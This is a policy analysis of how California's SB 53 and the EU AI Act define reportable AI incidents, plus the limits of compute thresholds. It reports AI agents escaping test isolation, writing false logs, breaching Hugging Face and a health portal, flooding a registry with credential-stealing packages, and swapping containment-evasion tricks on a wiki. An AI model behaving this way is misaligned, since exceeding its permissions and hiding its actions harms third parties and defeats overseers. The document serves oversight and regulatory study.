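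The law makes this kind of mistake likely. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the report must explain why the event qualifies. The developer therefore has to decide that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen before it has to report anything. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so it makes no sense to require it first.

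Requiring every element makes the problem worse. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers thought the breach had a 70 percent chance of meeting each of three disputed elements: deception, the evaluation condition and increased risk. If the three were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.7^3, or about 34 percent, and the lawyers could reasonably advise that OpenAI had no duty to report. If any one element were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.3^3, or about 97 percent. Arnold and Llerena recommend a change in this direction, which would let deception or loss of control trigger a report without requiring either.

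The disease-reporting rules avoid the problem by relying on questions that officials can answer before they have a diagnosis. In an AI version, the questions might be whether an event was unexpected and whether it had affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI could have answered "yes" to both on 21 July.

California has other ways to learn of an event, but they are weak. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The breach would appear in a summary only if OpenAI's assessment covered it. Members of the public, including Hugging Face, can also report incidents, but the same definition of an incident applies, and the state has to review only developers' reports. On 16 July OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own testing, so Hugging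 Face might not have been able to name the developer.

If the threshold is so high that almost nothing is reportable, an office that receives no reports also can't tell a careful company from a secretive one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Under a broader duty to report, a company that reported nothing while each of its rivals reported 20 events would stand out.

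The definition excludes some of the most informative events, which is a serious fault in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. California lets companies design their own safety practices while it collects the information it needs for later policy.

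### Why California chose a narrow law

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to collect a report on every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable because AI companies receive fraudulent emails just as other businesses do, and a safety office would learn little from a report on each one. But a rule could exclude such attacks and still cover the breach if it required a report whenever a company's own model entered a system without permission. Engineers can often tell whether that has happened without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

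Lawmakers also had political reasons to prefer a narrow definition. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI and other large technology companies had opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

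Wiener's next bill was SB 53, which an analysis for the California Assembly called "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, but nobody can test that, and he was running for Congress when he said it. Still, the veto of SB 1047 suggests that the choice in 2025 may have been between a narrow law and none.

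New York's bill originally covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The final law uses California's definition. The earlier wording would have covered stolen weights more easily, but a company would still have had to judge the risk before reporting.

Supporters of narrow laws also worry that a state will collect paperwork it can't use. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and warns that routine filings could bury the information that matters.

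Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is only partly true. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which concern who the law covers. The review does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the problem in July, and only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

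### Proposed repairs

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major developer to do so, although it had not supported the law until Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

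The word "could" is an improvement, because it covers attacks that fail. But the proposal is threat-specific. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that became public in October, in which Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. OpenAI's definition would probably not cover this incident, since the model apparently used a public form in the ordinary way.

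Newsom's order of 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asked state agencies to advise on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. Loss of control can lead to many kinds of harm, so this would cover more than OpenAI's proposal. But loss of control is still a named threat, and the order drew its examples from past events. In much the same way, SARS joined the list of diseases that countries must always report.

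Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest this could include unexpected information, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Only the second category is specific to particular dangers.

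GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This change is also general, because a near miss can involve any danger.

| Proposed trigger | Type | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidentiality | Threat-specific | Covered | Probably not covered |
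| Executive order: a range of loss-of-control incidents | Threat-specific, but broad | Covered | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| Arnold and Llerena: unexpected information, dangerous capabilities, safety failures | Mostly general | Covered | Covered |
| GovAI: near misses and incidents during development | General | Covered | Probably covered |

Each of these ideas needs a limit, because general wording can be vague. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss without requiring the possible harm to be serious, so almost any mistake by a capable model might fit. A legislature could narrow the definition to events in which a safeguard failed, so that a company would not have to report every dangerous request its model refused.

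What counts as "unexpected" also changes over time, as health officials found with resistant bacteria. Escapes from test environments could soon become just as familiar without becoming any safer.

A list of observable events would reduce the vagueness. It could include a model leaving its test environment, using a password that nobody had given it, or altering a log. Staff could report such an event without deciding whether the model had meant to deceive them. The list would be more precise than "loss of control" but less tied to one danger, since any of these steps could precede many different harms. It would still miss a model that harmed people only through conversation, so the law would also need a catch-all for serious events not on the list.

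Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow authority to refine the reporting rules as knowledge grows. The agency could add a new kind of event without waiting for a bill, and remove a kind that was already well understood. Companies might fear that the list would only get longer. To address that, the legislature could limit by statute how much information the agency can require in an initial report, and let the agency change which events require one.

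Reports also need a way to lead to an investigation. OpenAI set the scope of its outside investigation. The investigators examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI said it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation. GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data companies must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. These powers are general, because investigators can use them whatever the model did, but they are far from minimal, because an investigation can take months and expose a company's secrets.

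### The cost of too many reports

A simple notice takes little work. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. If 20 developers each filed 50 notices a year and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would take 1,000 hours. If 1 notice in 20 led to a 100-hour review, the reviews would take another 5,000 hours. At 1,700 working hours a year each, the work would occupy between three and four officials. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that follow-up would take much more time than reading the notices.

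However, the number of notices could grow quickly, because companies run many agents at once and each may try to open files it has no permission to use. The rules would also have to specify whether 700 agents attacking one company count as one incident or 700. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise some reports and file them periodically. For urgent events, they would accept a brief notice first and a fuller report once the company had dealt with the problem.

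Monitoring would probably cost developers more than reporting. OpenAI said that tightening security in its own training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such requirements could protect established developers from smaller rivals. This objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposal than against a broad duty to send short notices, because a threat-specific rule can cost more than a general one if it requires more work for each threat.

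A reporting duty might also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they could save themselves trouble by testing less and having less to report. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for the tests, while GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

One disclosure in July had a benefit to weigh against these costs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that made such incidents public. The July disclosure was useful to them even though it had not met California's definition.

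Voluntary disclosure has been slower in other cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its inquiry. A duty to send a short first notice would address that delay.

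The burdens of reporting and investigation favour requiring short notices for a broad range of events and detailed investigations for only a few. California's law requires very little information, but its reporting threshold is high enough to suit a much more demanding duty.

### What California has done since

On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations his order had requested. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the recommendations would expand incident reporting, but doesn't give a new definition. They would also make the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

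These proposals go well beyond fixing the definition. They would turn a fairly minimal law into an extensive one and bring back some ideas from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A shutdown power would make better reporting more urgent, because officials can't sensibly decide to stop a model if they only hear about its behaviour months later.

The recommendations do not change the law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at about the same time. They shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but this helps only with events that must be reported. Fischer and Presta wrote that, as of 30 November, no escape by an AI model had clearly qualified.

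Congress could also displace the incident-reporting rules in all three states by passing the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the bill does not make its ban on state rules depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the ban could survive and leave developers with no duty to report to either the states or the federal government.

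## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to this office. It is unclear whether that duty covered the breach, because lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for a different kind of product.

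### An inherited definition

The Act originally dealt only with AI systems that had a specific purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a set-up that puts a model to use, as Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

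Article 55(1)(c), one of the added rules, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. But the Act's only definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), still refers to AI systems. An incident counts if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm.

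| Harm | Does a cyberattack without physical damage qualify? |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Only if somebody suffers as a result |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only for certain targets, and Hugging Face is not one of them |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Perhaps, if the attacker takes personal data, but there is no public evidence of a serious enough infringement at Hugging Face |
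| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, because "property" seems to mean physical objects |

The Commission's draft guidance on AI systems does little to clarify when harm to property counts as serious. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the tests include how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. A company that restored its servers from backups within a week would have little permanent damage to show, even if the intruder had learned a great deal. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have widely criticised the vague and undefined terms in the definition of a serious incident.

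The definition does have one clear advantage over California's because it doesn't restrict how the harm is caused. A single death is enough, even if a model caused it in a way nobody had imagined. California's catastrophic-harm category has a far higher threshold and covers only three listed kinds of conduct by a model.

However, the European duty applies only after somebody has suffered harm. Under EU law, makers of medical devices must also report events that "might have led" to a death or a serious decline in someone's health, and lawmakers could have used similar wording for AI.

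### Reading the law by its purpose

In July 2025 the European Commission addressed the problem of cyberattacks without changing the Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say in paragraph 103, as LawAI recounts, that the Commission also regards serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents.

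The EU's Code of Practice has similar wording. Companies can sign this voluntary code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. Under Measure 9.3, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it.

One of the guidelines' examples is "(self-)exfiltration", which includes a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI concludes that the model may be the attacker as well as the target, although the guidelines could be read as covering only attacks on a model. On LawAI's reading, the Hugging Face breach would be covered. The word "serious" has no clear threshold. LawAI points to the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their false logs as signs that the breach was serious. These signs are sensible, but a company dealing with a new incident would have to decide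 for itself which signs count.

This approach is called purposive interpretation, which means interpreting a rule in light of its purpose. Incident reports exist so that the AI Office can learn about systemic risks that companies understand better than it does. Under a strict reading of "property", the office would not learn about one such risk. The EU's Court of Justice considers a rule's aims and context as well as its wording, so the Commission's reading has a reasonable legal basis.

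Revising the guidelines is also an easy way to adapt, because the Commission can do it without amending the Act. LawAI wants the Commission to clarify that providers should also report loss of control, harmful manipulation, and materialised or materially increased risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. LawAI would include near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk.

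But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts. Only the Commission enforces the rules for models, so its interpretation matters a great deal in practice, but a court could still reject it. The Commission's fix also added only cyber breaches, a danger people already expected, and the next surprise was of a different kind.

In early September 2026, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for evading their containment. Anyone can edit the site, so the agents apparently did not need to break in. The Code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises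 a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out that the incident fits neither category cleanly.

Signatories do have to consider a wider range of events in their own risk management. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that near misses appear three times in the Code. A near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and companies also consider near misses when identifying systemic risks. Signatories submit these frameworks and model reports to the Commission, so the AI Office could still learn of a near miss. It would probably do so later than through an incident report, and from the company's own summary.

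### Models that are not on the market

The Act essentially applies only to models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act. The reporting duty applies even if a model on the market contributes only indirectly to a serious incident. The provider must then report the "relevant information", and a report that omitted the internal model would leave out the main attacker. The argument is plausible, but it depends on Sol's launch date. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the incident.

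*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers say the Act's research exemption puts testing entirely outside its scope. LawAI replies that the Act requires providers to do adversarial testing. It also cites authors who argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the Act can't be enforced against it until launch.

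This doubt is a particular problem for a system meant to reveal new dangers, because developers often first see unfamiliar behaviour in models they are still testing. LawAI suggests requiring reports on purely internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial effect within the EU, but is unsure whether the current Act allows this.

In its advice to California, LawAI proposes a simpler rule that places the reporting duty on the developer. A frontier developer would have to report a qualifying incident whether the model was public, internal or still in training, so staff would not have to settle the model's legal status before reporting.

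### What OpenAI reported

Besides the wiki, two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents became known after the Hugging Face breach. One involved RubyGems, a software package registry for the Ruby programming language, and the other was the breach of the Australian government's health portal.

| Incident in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
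| Australian health portal, June | Breached the portal | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into the company's systems | Yes |
| German wiki, spring | Used the site as a message board | Sources conflict |

Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident in September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

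If OpenAI's account is complete, it may not have had to report the incident. If the agents did try to steal credentials, the incident looks much more like a cyberattack, though it is unclear whether an attempt is serious enough to require a report. The Commission has not clarified whether companies must report near misses, so OpenAI could still defend not reporting it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. When reporters asked about it on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report." Hennis and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took him to mean a report on the wiki. But Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

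If Euractiv is right, OpenAI's known choices fit a narrow reading of the duty, under which it reports only the most serious events. If the others are right, OpenAI reported an event that barely fits the definition and left out RubyGems, which seems to fit it better. The Commission could show which account is right by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with dates and subjects but no confidential details.

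This sample is small and skewed because it covers one company and only incidents that became public. It excludes any that OpenAI reported in confidence and nobody leaked. But it shows that the AI Office could not count on learning about RubyGems through the reporting duty.

The duty also leaves the judgement to a provider that may not know enough to make it. In September, OpenAI still could not confirm what its agents had been trying to do in May. Under a rule like the one for unexplained disease outbreaks, it could have reported that its agents had published hundreds of packages on an outside registry and left the agents' purpose to a later inquiry.

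When a company does report an incident, Article 78(5) of the Act allows EU regulators to share the information with their American counterparts. California officials could in principle learn this way about an event that their own state's law did not cover.

### What the Commission can now enforce

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. All the incidents in the table began before it had those powers, so they show how OpenAI behaved when the AI Office could not yet fine companies for failing to report. Companies may report more now that it can.

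The office can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures, and in serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also says that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period, so providers need to check which of their models the rules now cover.

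The AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and uses its formal powers when these fall short, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their agents hacked outside organisations, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The Commission's first requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

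These powers are broader than the reporting duty. Officials can ask about a model's security without first proving that a serious incident occurred, but they have to know what to ask. The enforcement unit had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web, so it cannot routinely search every developer's logs for events that nobody has mentioned.

Doubt about the definition also weakens the threat of a fine. A fine deters a company from hiding an incident only if p × F > G, where p is the chance of discovery, F the fine and G the gain from silence. If q is the chance that a court accepts the Commission's reading of the law, the condition becomes

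p × q × F > G

Suppose a provider has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 20 and the Commission is certain to win in court, the expected fine is at most €30 million. If the Commission has only an even chance of winning, the expected fine is at most €15 million, the same as if the maximum fine were halved.

Doubt can also lead a cautious company to report more, because an unnecessary report is less trouble than a dispute with the regulator. OpenAI had particular reason to be cautious in September, when it was publicly promising to disclose more.

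### Protection for companies that report

Companies that sign the Code recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal compares this with the EU's data-protection rules, under which a company that reports a breach does not automatically face a penalty. The firm adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice. A report may also reveal facts that lead to a fine for something else, such as poor security.

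LawAI therefore suggests a safe harbour like aviation's, which would shield companies from sanctions if they report incidents. In a softer version, the AI Office would promise to presume good faith and to focus on monitoring companies that report all their incidents. It could do this through guidance, but companies might not trust a promise that the office could later withdraw.

A full safe harbour could reward carelessness, because a company might ignore a known weakness and escape punishment by filing a report once the weakness caused harm. A safer rule would protect only prompt and complete reports and exclude repeated failures of the same kind.

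*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, helps explain why this balance is difficult. It examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and identifies seven design choices. The EU's rules for models combine these choices roughly as follows.

| Design choice | The EU duty for general-purpose models |
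|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | The provider, to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights, plus security on the Commission's reading |
| How close the event came to harm | Actual harm or a serious breach, with near misses uncertain |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | The AI Office knows who is reporting |
| What follows a report | Possible requests for information, corrective measures or fines |

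Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely to a body that cannot punish them, but accountability requires the power to punish. They suggest building separate systems. The EU could keep mandatory reporting for serious incidents and add a confidential channel for near misses, run by an organisation that cannot issue fines.

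They also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent. Independent researchers supplied the information about RubyGems, which would not have been found through provider reports alone.

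### Harm with more than one cause

Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. They may send an incomplete report first. The Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

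Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission, in its draft guidance on Article 73, assumed that one system and one event would cause each incident. Their counterexamples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems also reacted to one another and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.

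The criticism is fair, though the Act is broader than the draft because it covers harm that a system causes "indirectly". The fuel example might not qualify even if a single program had caused the price rise, because drivers who pay a few cents more per litre have suffered no physical damage. Allowing for several causes would not help unless the Commission also accepted a wider range of harms.

Each provider would also struggle to notice such an event. Under the draft guidance, the reporting deadline starts once a provider has found a causal link to its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If five pricing programs each respond normally to the other four, each maker may find no fault to report, and somebody would have to look at all five to see the problem. Fernández Ashman and colleagues note that the draft offers no structured way for users, academics or whistleblowers to report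 incidents, though they might be the first to see the pattern. The postponement gives the Commission time to add such a route.

### Flexibility and legal certainty

The July 2025 guidelines were meant to give companies legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Purposive interpretation allows an old definition to cover a new danger, but it reduces that certainty because companies have to predict how officials and judges will understand the law's purpose. A large developer can pay lawyers to argue for the narrowest reading, while a smaller one may not know that the text can be read in more than one way.

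LawAI suggested a way to reduce this conflict in its advice to California. Companies would have to report a list of observable events, along with anything else they themselves believed was important to public safety, public health or national security. This second duty would cover unfamiliar dangers without requiring companies to guess what a court would think.

A company could avoid the second duty by deliberately not forming an opinion. LawAI would counter this by requiring companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve evidence for five years. An investigator could then compare what a company reported with what its staff wrote at the time.

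The EU could apply the same division to penalties. It could fine companies for failing to report events on a clear list, use the broader purpose of the law to invite reports of anything else, and protect those who send them. A company that misread the broad part might then send an unnecessary report or miss one, but it would not face a fine it could not have foreseen. The AI Office could put such a list in its guidelines fairly quickly, but making it binding would probably require new legislation.

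Until then, reporting outside the clear cases is largely up to the companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. The company published one in September 2026, after the wiki incident became public, and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models. LawAI welcomes OpenAI's willingness to share information but warns that other companies may be less open, and that competition could make any company less willing to share.

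## Training compute as the test of which models are covered

The reporting duties in the EU and California depend on how much computation went into training a model. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the rules in California's SB 53 start at 10^26. When lawmakers chose these numbers, very few models exceeded them. By December 2026, some of the world's most capable models fell below California's threshold.

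### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators want to know which models may be dangerous before anyone can misuse them. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the best early sign of danger available. Research had found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, and such models tend to be more capable in general. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they fail.

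A developer can also estimate compute before training starts. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. The company that supplies the computing power can check the total without seeing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the line will usually end up with a weaker model.

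Compute is also a general test, because it doesn't refer to any particular threat. A model can exceed 10^26 training operations whether it is good at hacking, biology or something nobody has thought to examine.

Heim and Koessler knew that compute was a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk, so they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. Companies whose models exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test those models, and the results would help determine the necessary precautions. Catching some harmless models is acceptable because the later tests can clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse because it may get no further scrutiny.

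### What the two lines trigger

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The model counts as a frontier model and its maker as a frontier developer |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
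| Extra test for large companies | None | Revenue above $500 million a year brings further duties, such as publishing a safety framework |
| Who can change the line | The European Commission | The state legislature |

The EU's compute threshold is easier to correct. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that EU officials can raise or lower it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

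An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations.

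### An early objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argued that the thresholds were a mistake from the start, because the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Better data and training methods were letting small models outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Such comparisons exaggerate the point, because compute also depends on how much text a model trains on, and a small model can train on far more. She also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number.

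Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. If compute is only used to decide which models deserve a closer look, it doesn't have to measure risk precisely. This is a good answer to the complaint about large but harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint about small and capable models, because the threshold never flags them.

Methods that improve a model after its main training run also make training compute a less reliable test. Heim and Koessler reported that such methods could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26 while its total stayed close to the EU's threshold. The EU and California both count the operations used in later stages of training, but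 that count doesn't measure how much those stages improve the model.

### More models above the line

By April 2025, developers had released about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and 2 trained with more than 10^26. To forecast how these numbers would grow, Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated how much of it would go into training, and divided that among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

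| Line | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Some of these models would not come under the EU's rules, because their developers will release them only in other countries. But the AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people in July 2026, so if the Act did cover all 165 models, each person would have four or five to supervise on average.

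*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the state's yearly review as a response to a similar risk, that cheaper computing would bring more and more developers within the law.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued such a low threshold would burden small developers, who find fixed costs harder to absorb. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher.

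### Frontier models below the line

But four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the figure includes training after the main run. California also counts that training, so the figure can be fairly compared with the state's threshold.

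Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because training one model with more than 10^26 operations is enough. One commenter on the forum post guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed that threshold. But some of California's duties apply to each model separately. According to National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a model below the threshold. An accident involving such a model also could not count as a critical safety incident, even if it killed someone.

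The disclosure casts doubt on how accurately outsiders can check training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. The same commenter had estimated that some earlier Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several used less than 10^26. A regulator would need records from the developer or its computing supplier to check compute more accurately.

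It also weakens Sacks's comparison, because many frontier models are evidently much closer to 10^25 than he suggested. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 may also be too high if other developers have cut their training compute in the same way.

### How fast a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, the compute needed after t years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today is

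10^26 ÷ 6^t

After one year, a developer would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as the original, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. After about 15 months, the requirement would fall below the EU's threshold too, so neither would cover the model. After two years, it would be only 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

It is uncertain how fast training is becoming more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, matching the 10^26-operation model would still take 2.8 × 10^25 operations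 after two years.

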